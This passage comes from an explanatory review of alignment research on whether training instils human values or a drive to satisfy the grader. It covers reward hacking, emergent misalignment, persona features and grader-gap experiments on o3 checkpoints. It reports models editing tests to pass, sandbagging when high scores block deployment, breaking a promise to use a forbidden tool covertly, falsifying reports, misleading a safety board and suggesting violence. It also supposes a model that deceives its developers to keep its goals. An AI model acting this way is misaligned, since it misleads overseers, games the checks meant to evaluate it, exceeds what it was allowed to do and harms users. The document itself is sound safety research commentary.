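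Here d, the share of training examples where two concepts disagree, is zero, so the concept with the head start should win. But the head start was easy to overcome. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents, the first copy followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and the second copy's rate of maximising profit fell to 46%. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in a similar share of levels also had a large effect on the agents.

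The earlier formula makes this less surprising. If 10% of labels were wrong, 164 disagreements would provide about 416 bits of evidence, far more than the 30-bit head start in the earlier example. The labels here contained no errors, so the evidence was even stronger. With the noise in the chatbot example, where 40% of the labels in a conflict go against the proxy, 164 disagreements would provide only about 19 bits, too few to overcome a 30-bit head start. The fragility in this experiment therefore doesn't rule out Wentworth's window.

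Another run gives a reason to doubt that noise would help much. The researchers made 10% of the examples favour the Charter and another 10% favour profit, and left the rest ambiguous. Evenly divided labels shouldn't move a Bayesian learner away from the rule it started with, but both copies' preference for the rule they had read about weakened. A neural network can learn to choose each option part of the time instead of treating the conflicting labels as errors, so noisy ratings may weaken a concept of human values even when they don't favour any particular proxy.

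The type of training also mattered. In another model, reading the Charter documents changed how often the model followed the Charter by 34% after training on ambiguous examples, but by only 8% after training with rewards on ambiguous tasks. With rewards, the models mostly chose profit regardless of what they had read. Profit may have been the easier rule to learn, since it requires comparing prices, while the Charter requires several checks in a fixed order.

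When the researchers let the model reason before answering, it often discussed the Charter, sometimes in phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then chose the more profitable crew anyway. They couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. After training that included the 2% of contradictory examples, the model now usually chose profit, but in conversation it endorsed the Charter about as often as before. Asking a chatbot about its values would therefore be a poor way to find out which concept guides it.

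The experiment has limits as evidence about human values. The researchers ran most conditions only once, and their documents included many worked examples of AIs following the Charter. The documents also had less effect on compliance with rules that the later examples left out. For two such rules, they raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. This weakness matters because human values would have to guide a model in many situations that its training never covers.

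### What new associations can and cannot do

Documents can also change what a model learns from training on bad behaviour. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion parameters on documents in which AIs behave badly only in a special mode, marked by an invented word. They then trained the model to give harmful advice, with a prompt placing it in that mode, and tested it without the word. It gave misaligned answers to questions on other subjects 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model that had the same prompts and harmful examples but hadn't read the documents.

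The invented word had no prior meaning, so the model must have learned from the documents how to interpret its later training. However, the benefit didn't appear reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts similar to those used in training also brought back some of the bad behaviour, even when they didn't include the word.

In a smaller experiment, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial dataset and increased the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. On the hardest task, this raised how often bad behaviour spread to other subjects after narrow training from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, it made little difference.

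Jose and Stastny's work is especially relevant to the commenter's argument because it used documents about reward hacking. They first gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, documents in which AIs that hack their rewards also tend to judge ethical questions by consequences. They then altered coding tests to be wrong and rewarded the model for passing them, which required cheating. The model learned to cheat and also gave many more answers based on consequences. Neither the documents nor the rewards alone increased such answers much. The documents had linked the two traits, so training on one also strengthened the other.

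The same method failed to break a link that a model already had between cheating and other bad behaviour. A model that learns to cheat on its tests, which is called reward hacking, can start to behave badly in unrelated situations too. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent this with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model came to describe hacking more favourably, even under pressure to say otherwise. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't read the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link instead of breaking it. Stating in the prompt during training that hacking was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehaviour in models that hadn't read the documents.

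If this is right, a developer can't easily use a smaller number of reassuring documents to cancel out what a model has learned from years of public writing about reward hacking. The experiment used one model and about 200 million tokens, though, and a larger or better set of documents might work.

The documents also made the model learn to cheat sooner and more reliably. Nearly every run with them learned to cheat within 10 to 15 training steps. Runs that learned to cheat ended up cheating almost all the time, whether or not the model had read the documents. This is what the commenter's argument predicts if reading about a flaw reduces D. But the documents both described the hacks and approved of them, and the training prompts already contained hints about how to cheat. Documents that described the same hacks without approving of them would show how much of the speed-up comes from knowledge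 alone.

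## What a model adopts early in training and what it adopts later

Wentworth expects a system to find the proxy eventually, so his argument depends on the system adopting human values first and keeping them long enough to be useful. Researchers can't tell from a finished model whether that happened, because a chatbot that flatters its users today might have cared about their interests for half of its training or not at all. They need checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save during training.

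### Understanding a goal before having one

*Order Matters for Deceptive Alignment* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect a model to adopt the intended goal first. It is about deceptive alignment, in which a model has some other goal, knows it is in training, and behaves well so that training won't change that goal. The essay argues that deceptive alignment is likely mainly if the model acquires the other goal before it understands what its developers want.

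Pretrained language models seem to get a good idea from text of what it means to follow instructions within ethical limits before later training makes them pursue anything over a long stretch of work. Gradient descent can then direct this new goal-seeking behavior toward the concept the model already has. This takes a small change to the model, whereas a goal unrelated to the task would take a larger one and earn less reward. A model that already pursues the intended goal has no other goal to protect.

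This argument is fairly persuasive against arbitrary goals, such as the CoinRun agent's "move right". It is much weaker against the grader concept, because a pretrained model also understands that concept before it pursues goals. If a model starts post-training with an equally good idea of what users want and what a grader will reward, we can't use the order of learning to predict which it will adopt.

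It is also unclear when a language model starts to have goals. A pretrained model can continue a story about a generous doctor or a student who wants top marks, so it already contains many patterns of goal-directed behaviour, including some aimed at pleasing an examiner. Post-training may strengthen one of these patterns rather than give a goal to a model that had none.

Even if the intended goal comes first, it may not last. Suppose our chatbot begins by wanting to give honest advice. Each time the raters prefer flattery, training moves it a little further from honesty. A chatbot that understood this could protect its honesty by flattering the raters until training ended. But it would then be deceiving its developers, even if for a good cause, and they would have trouble telling it apart from a chatbot that only wanted the raters' votes.

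### Quality that rises and then falls

The best-known curves of this kind come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for people, since asking real people would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its judgements, then either selected the language model answers that scored best on one of the smaller models or trained the language model to score well on it. The proxy score from the smaller model kept rising, but the large model's score, which represented true quality, rose at first and then fell.

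The simplest version involves no further training. The language model writes n answers to a question, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. They found that true quality, measured from its starting level, follows

R(d) = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how fast errors in the proxy reduce the gain. With reinforcement learning, the formula becomes R(d) = d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls.

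For example, with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks with a gain of 1.0 at d = 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. Keeping the best of 22,000 gives d = 3 and a gain of only 0.75, even though the proxy score is higher.

Choosing among more answers doesn't change the model, so any goals it has are the same at the peak and after it. The pattern only resembles the sequence Wentworth describes, in which the system serves people first and the proxy later. The highest-scoring of ten answers is usually good, while the highest-scoring of thousands is more likely to be one whose proxy score is too high. A fall in quality therefore doesn't show that a model has swapped one concept for another. Reinforcement learning does change the model, but the same fall could come from learned habits that score well because of the reward model's quirks. To find out whether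 a concept of the grader guides the model, researchers have to change what the model believes about the grader.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The paper measures reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. It doesn't rely on the model's written reasoning, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it.

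The researchers began with coding style choices that don't affect whether a program works. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a longer for-loop. The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. They trained a second copy on documents in which the reverse was true, and gave both copies the same programming tasks.

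A summary on OpenAI's website, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), calls the difference between the copies the grader gap. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, then

grader gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

If the first copy used comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap would be 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users instead would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither would have a gap of zero.

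Teaching a model only that the grader likes comprehensions wouldn't be enough, because the model may assume that users like them too and write them to help users. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early trials. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented European regulation that favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the regulation, so it wrote comprehensions. Putting the grader's preferences in direct conflict with the users' rules out the explanation that the model writes comprehensions to help users.

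The new documents described only what each party rewards or prefers, whereas some of the documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment described how an AI behaves. Each side of a conflict had about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model may treat such a statement as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, took the conflict between grader and user to be a test and wrote its code in the user's preferred style. It could have done so because it cares about users or because it thinks its real grader would reward siding with them.

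### The gap over one training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run in the development of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. This run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, which they included as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions.

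They compared the checkpoints in log-odds because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. With logit(R) = ln(R / (1 − R)), the gap becomes

Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the rates for the two copies. They averaged this over the three style choices and 14 coding tests.

The average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one against each of the other parties: users, the leadership and European law. The estimated probability of an increase was 1.000 to three decimal places in all three cases. The gaps between the other parties, which served as controls, were close to zero and changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any authority in its documents. However, the gap between users and European law probably also grew slightly, with a probability of 0.98.

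These probabilities account for the limited number of answers but not for variation between training runs, because the researchers trained only one copy per setting. In a separate check, they retrained a smaller model five times on overlapping samples of the documents, and the rates stayed within 6 points of each other.

The growth was clear for short Python problems but less certain for a set of longer programming exercises, where the probability of growth was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on which party was compared with the grader. On tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank. The researchers don't know why. The model may seek reward less on those tasks, or it may just recall the documents less often.

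Better recall is also the most serious alternative explanation for the overall trend. A model that remembers more of what it read about graders would show a larger gap even if it cared about graders no more than before. In the longest fifth of the models' reasoning on ten of the tests, the documents' claims appeared in about 1% of cases at the early checkpoint and 11% at the late one.

The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pair that included the grader. However, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten tests. The trend probably isn't due to recall alone, but the comparison relies on a few unusual answers from the early checkpoint.

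### Honesty that depended on the grader

Few people care much about quotation marks and loops, so Højmark and colleagues ran a similar experiment on honesty. One set of documents said the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. In the test, the model needed a file-editing tool to finish a programming task, but a supervisor would give it the permissions it needed only if it promised never to use that tool.

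| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. In one transcript, the late model's reasoning stated that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure and that the unit tests would fail if the model kept its word. The model then made the promise and used the tool without telling the supervisor.

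The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks. Reading that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior a great deal. We would expect this if the late model already assumed that its grader rewarded finished tasks, which would be a reasonable guess after long training on them.

The same pattern appeared in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The model's belief about the grader had a small effect on its behavior at the early checkpoint and a large effect at the late one. So the late model can behave honestly, but whether it does in these tests depends heavily on its belief about what will score well.

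### Whether the gap measures reward-seeking

To check the method on models whose goals they already knew, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. The version trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 points.

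The version trained to please users gave less convincing results, and it leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three tests. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. Alternatively, something in the documents may make the grader more persuasive than the other parties. Such a constant bias would distort the size of any single gap but would not explain why the gap grew between checkpoints given the same documents.

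A second check used models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had rewarded the models for passing coding tests by any means, and they had learned to edit the tests. When the style choice was between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that had learned to hack. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b adopted hacking more strongly than Kimi.

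The documents contained nothing about editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain why these models also changed their coding style to suit the grader. Training on one exploit seems to have strengthened a more general tendency to satisfy the grader. This supports the idea that the grader concept can spread from tasks where it increases reward to tasks where it doesn't affect reward.

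The difference between the two original models is harder to interpret. Both were presumably trained on plenty of text about exams and AI training, yet one had a gap of 33 points and Kimi had almost none. If training on text about graders were enough to make a model seek reward, Kimi's gap should have been larger. But the documents were about OpenAI's grader, and Kimi, which comes from another company, may not have treated that grader as its own.

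The study has other limits. Most of its tasks are short, and its evidence about change over time comes from a single training run. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably. When they find no gap in a new model, they can't tell whether the model doesn't seek reward or just didn't absorb the documents. This uncertainty matters most for the early checkpoint.

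### How reasoning about graders grew

OpenAI had already examined the written reasoning from the same training run in a March 2026 study of what it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story the model has been given. In one test, the model privately answers a survey about what upgrades it would like. It is then asked for a copy of its answers for a safety board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. The model is metagaming if it wonders whether a hidden evaluation will compare the two sets of answers.

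Metagaming became more common during training, in tests of both alignment and engineering ability. A narrower kind, in which the model's output mentions that this may be an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of cases in the alignment tests, although the run included no training on such tests. It stayed at zero in the engineering tests. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, which also occurred in a test where reasoning length hardly changed.

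The model's incentives affected how much it reasoned about being evaluated. In one test, the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. This reasoning rose significantly over training in that version, but not in a version where a low score would block deployment. This resembles Anthropic's finding that grader awareness was concentrated in environments where a model could exploit its grader.

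The model also rarely wrote words such as "watchers" or "scoreboard" early in the run. Later it used them more often, and more often to mean something outside the scenario that was observing or scoring it. The model had presumably learned the general idea of a grader in pretraining, as the commenter on Wentworth's post would expect. But the change in vocabulary suggests that reinforcement learning developed the idea further, in which case the concept that guides a late checkpoint may differ slightly from the one learned in pretraining.

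OpenAI also reports seeing very little successful reward hacking in the training environments over this period. This fits poorly with the earlier calculation, in which training strengthens the proxy relative to human values only when the two conflict. Reasoning about graders increased even though OpenAI rarely saw the model benefit from such a conflict. Some exploits may have gone unnoticed. But thinking about the grader can also help with honest work, so reward would strengthen it even if the grader had no flaws. For example, a programmer who asks which unusual inputs the hidden tests might cover will write better code, which also benefits the user.

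If that is what happened, Wentworth's window gives less protection than the formula implies. The formula compares two fully formed concepts that earn the same reward whenever they agree. A model that thinks about its grader may earn slightly more even on tasks where the grader and the user want the same thing, because it notices sooner what the task requires. Noisy ratings and rare conflicts would then do little to stop training from strengthening the grader concept.

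More reasoning about oversight didn't always lead to worse actions. In the survey test, the model gave the safety board misleading answers at a high rate throughout the run, with no significant net change. A model can reason about graders without being guided by them. The July study is more informative because it changed the model's beliefs and measured what the model then did.

Safety training before o3's release had mixed effects. In the test with falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test where high scores block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Where metagaming and misconduct both fell, OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or to stop writing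 down its thoughts about oversight.

### What a small early gap can mean

In the promise test, the early checkpoint was less sensitive to beliefs about its grader than the late one, with a gap of 16 points compared with 78, but it wasn't more honest. It was already breaking its promise in a large share of cases before it read any documents. This doesn't fit Wentworth's sequence, in which something like human values is in charge at first and the grader takes over later. The early checkpoint's rates after reading the documents, 40% and 24%, were both well below its original rate, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general.

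The early checkpoint also readily followed the grader's preferences when the prompt stated them. In a separate experiment, the researchers put the conflicting style preferences in the user's message and asked the model to consider each party's wishes. The early checkpoint then favoured the grader over users by 56 points and over OpenAI's leadership by 50. The late checkpoint's gaps were 69 and 48. When the preferences were elsewhere in the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. These figures are a poor guide to how reward-seeking changes over training, partly because the late checkpoint generally responded less to instructions in a prompt. Still, they show that the early checkpoint could use a grader's preference and would often put it ahead of a user's.

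Such a model could have a small gap after reading documents because it rarely recalls them. Suppose it recalls the documents in a fraction r of its answers, favours the grader by s points in those answers, and ignores the documents in the rest. Its gap is then r × s. A model that recalls the documents in a tenth of its answers, and always follows the grader when it does, has a gap of 10 points. A model that always recalls them but favours the grader by only 10 points has the same gap. The early checkpoint explicitly mentioned the documents much less often, so weak recall could explain at least some of its small gap.

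The comparisons without the grader support the same conclusion. If the early model had been guided by what people want, we might expect it to give users' preferences more weight than an obscure regulation about loops. But the gap between users and European law was small, and the models almost never mentioned any party except the grader in their reasoning. Perhaps the early model did not strongly favor any party and wrote code the way it had learned to from text. A model that doesn't seek reward may be acting on human values, but it may also be acting out of habit, imitation or indifference.

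On Wentworth's account, the influence of what people want should start high and fall during training, while the influence of the grader should start low and rise. The o3 checkpoints give fairly good evidence for the grader's rising influence but none for the other prediction, because nobody measured how much people's interests, apart from their stated preferences, influenced the model. The earliest checkpoint had also already been through some reinforcement learning, so the model could have already dropped whatever it adopted first.

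The run wasn't a fair test of Wentworth's proposal in any case, because it was meant to make the model more capable. A concept of the grader helps a model pass unit tests much more than a concept of human values does, so the rewards gave the grader concept an advantage that it might not have had in training on people's ratings. Companies now do a lot of this kind of training, so the result matters for current systems, but it leaves open what would happen in the conditions Wentworth described.

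## Narrow training that changes a model's general character

The o3 run was meant to build capability, so it provides little evidence about how readily training selects a moral concept. Another group of experiments is more relevant. Researchers fine-tune a model on bad examples from one subject, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, and then ask it about other subjects. Sometimes the model gives harmful answers on those subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

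### Insecure code and bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for Python code and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

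*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. When they trained a model on the same kind of code but had the user ask for insecure examples for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. This suggests that the model had picked up on the apparent intent behind the code.

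Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that code wasn't essential. They wrote correct and incorrect answers to questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers didn't. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

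Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in much smaller models, with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, using data such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers remained coherent, so the misaligned answers weren't just a sign of a broken model.

### Why the broad trait can be easier to learn

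The training examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad trait, "be harmful". The two never conflict on those examples, so the model should adopt whichever it can represent more easily, as the CoinRun agents did. It often adopts the broad trait, at least in part. This suggests that a pretrained model can easily represent moral character, or at least its negative side, which supports Wentworth's premise and is evidence against the idea that models always adopt the narrow rule.

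The narrow rule may be longer than the general one. If a model already has a concept of harmful advice, then "give harmful advice, but only about cars" requires that concept plus a condition. Nadaf found that a fixed amount of bad data produced more broad misalignment when it was spread over four subjects. This fits that explanation, because a narrow rule would then have to cover all four.

Narrow training with rewards can also make a model broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving inaccurate answers, and many of them became broadly misaligned. A model that imitates thousands of bad answers could pick up a malicious character from their wording, but a reward carries much less information than a written answer. The researchers therefore concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already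 represents it.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different training procedure would find the narrow rule. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with different learning schedules, which control the size of the training steps at each stage. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one fitted the financial data better and also behaved better on other subjects. On 24 questions, the largest such advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100. On 320 questions it was only about 2 points, so the larger gaps were probably noise.

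The runs that learned the bad financial advice more thoroughly generally also behaved worse elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one. But the schedule experiment covered only one model and one dataset. Changing the schedule is also a mild intervention, so the runs may all have reached much the same solution and missed a narrower one.

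### A character the model already had

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder they had trained on GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text to compare the features active before and after the model was fine-tuned on bad advice. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment responded mostly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm and satire.

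"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" proposes that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including bad ones. Fine-tuning then strengthens a character that makes the training examples more likely, along with that character's other behaviour. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some models. The internal change can come before any visible one. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona was already clearly more active, although the model's misalignment score was still zero.

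*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice produced misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after good advice. Strengthening a single feature in one model raised the rate to 62% without any bad training data. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect.

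The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on those documents didn't reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. This matters for the commenter's argument about training text because reading about a behaviour may give a model the concept, but training it to answer that way seems much more effective at making it act on the concept. The wording of machine-written text could also explain part of the difference.

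Nadaf tested whether the internal structure behind this change exists before any bad fine-tuning. He had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same response after two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected who it took the speaker to be. These differences pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects. When he removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

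This is strong evidence that the character was already in the model for training to select, but it has two weaknesses as support for Wentworth's view. The model had already been through post-training, so the structure may not come from pretraining alone. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the experiment didn't separate the narrow rule from the broad trait. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) adds that separately trained models have similar misalignment directions, but that this similarity doesn't establish whether the same components produce the bad behaviour in each model.

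*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning wears away the safety training that kept a model's bad behaviour in check, so the model need not adopt a villain's character. However, Wang and colleagues found that imitation training caused about as much emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training as in the safety-trained version. Erosion can't be the whole explanation there. It may still contribute in other cases, since Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment even after training on the *highest*-voted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, though the lowest-voted answers caused more.

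### How far the change spreads

"Be harmful" is too simple a description of what these models learn. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of training. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards, their measure is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model always misbehaves. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed.

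Both extreme results are uncertain. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen's unusual architecture, which might explain why Qwen barely changed. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run. Even so, it would be wrong to assume that every pretrained model becomes malicious after a few thousand bad examples.

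The change also depends on how closely a question resembles the training data. In all 12 settings tested in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), answers were less evil when the original model represented the question as further from the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers later became. A model that had simply adopted the goal of doing harm could pursue it just as well on questions unlike its training data.

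The clearest evidence comes from training on a mix of good and bad examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

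They found the same with insecure code. After training on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when the prompt also told it to format its answer as a Python string. The small share of helpful chat was enough to confine the misaligned answers to contexts that resembled the insecure code, much as a few randomly placed coins changed what the CoinRun agents pursued.

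In a context that looked like code, the model still gave harmful answers about other things, so it wasn't just following the narrow rule "write insecure code". The trait affected many topics but appeared only in a narrow range of contexts. A model could hold human values in the same way, acting on them in ordinary conversation but on something else in long coding tasks, where its training rewarded different behaviour.

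These results also weaken the comparison with the security course. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained on the educational examples, was misaligned when a prompt contained cues from that training. In Nadaf's smaller model, the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the insecure version. Intent made a small difference to that model's first training step, but the difference did not appear in its answers.

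### Villainy is easier to specify than human values

A concept of evil can be easy for a model to learn without a concept of good being equally easy. A villain only has to violate some value badly, and there are many ways to do that. A chatbot that recommends bank robbery is plainly harmful whatever it thinks about privacy or fairness to future generations. Acting on human values means getting all of them roughly right and weighing them against one another. Reversing a "comically evil" stock character from fiction would not show a model how to weigh them, and might make it only conspicuously nice.

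The misaligned models don't seem to share one complete concept of evil. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight standard questions. In the typical pair, at least one kind of bad behaviour differed by 0.28 on their scale, four times the difference they would expect from the choice of test questions. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code more often wrote about control or invading privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations.

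Most of these experiments also don't test Wentworth's most serious rival, the grader concept, because imitation training has no grader. In the experiments that used rewards, a model could have learned only that its grader rewarded wrong answers, and remained decent elsewhere. The bad behaviour spread, which suggests that the model learned more than that. But those experiments rewarded bad advice, which a malicious character would give anyway, whereas a chatbot rewarded for flattery can please its raters without malice.

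Training on cheating is closer to that case, and it had a different effect. Wang and colleagues tested models that had learned to cheat on coding tests, and none gave a misaligned answer on the main evaluation. But the models became more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools they didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a task. A concept of satisfying the grader would explain this at least as well as a concept of villainy, and Redwood's test-editing models showed larger grader gaps. So evidence that models adopt a concept of villainy rather than a narrow rule doesn't show that they would adopt human values rather than the concept of satisfying the grader.

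### Training on narrow good behaviour

Wentworth needs good character to spread in the same way. This is hard to test on an ordinary chatbot because it already behaves well. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore began with a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained only to be helpful. More than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe.

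They fine-tuned each copy on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 good responses to requests from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. They removed harassment examples that involved weapons and illegal-acts examples that involved misinformation, to test those subjects separately. All the copies became much safer, both in general and on the held-out subjects. Even the worst copy gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original.

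However, a model could get much of this improvement from a simple rule such as "decline requests that sound harmful", which wouldn't help with a user's weak business plan. The researchers had written the good responses according to four outlooks: judging actions by their consequences, following moral duties, cultivating virtues, and deferring to human authority. This allowed a more demanding test, in which they asked each model whether it agreed with statements typical of these outlooks.

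Even narrow training usually gave models the general outlook behind the examples. A model trained on consequence-based responses to one kind of harmful request agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with duty-based ones. The effect was weaker for deference to authority. Pretrained models therefore seem able to adopt several moral characters easily, and a small set of examples can select one of them. This gives some support to Wentworth's claim that training can use moral concepts from pretraining, but less to the idea that "human values" is a single concept already present in the model. The test also relied on the models' stated agreement, which may not match their behavior. The model in the trading experiment endorsed the Charter while choosing profit.

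Narrow training on good data can also reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code after it had been trained on insecure code. About 120 examples reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. This probably restored a character that earlier post-training had built, which is easier than creating one. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) cites a finding that training on bad advice suppresses features for explanatory, helpful behaviour and that reactivating them realigns the model. It proposes rewarding beneficial traits directly, in the hope that they will spread across subjects.

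Later training on good behavior may repair a model less fully than tests suggest. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat. The models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the coding data. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on narrow harmful data, all of them became misaligned, including the one that had been given text about well-behaved AIs throughout pretraining.

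## What the errors of current models are evidence for

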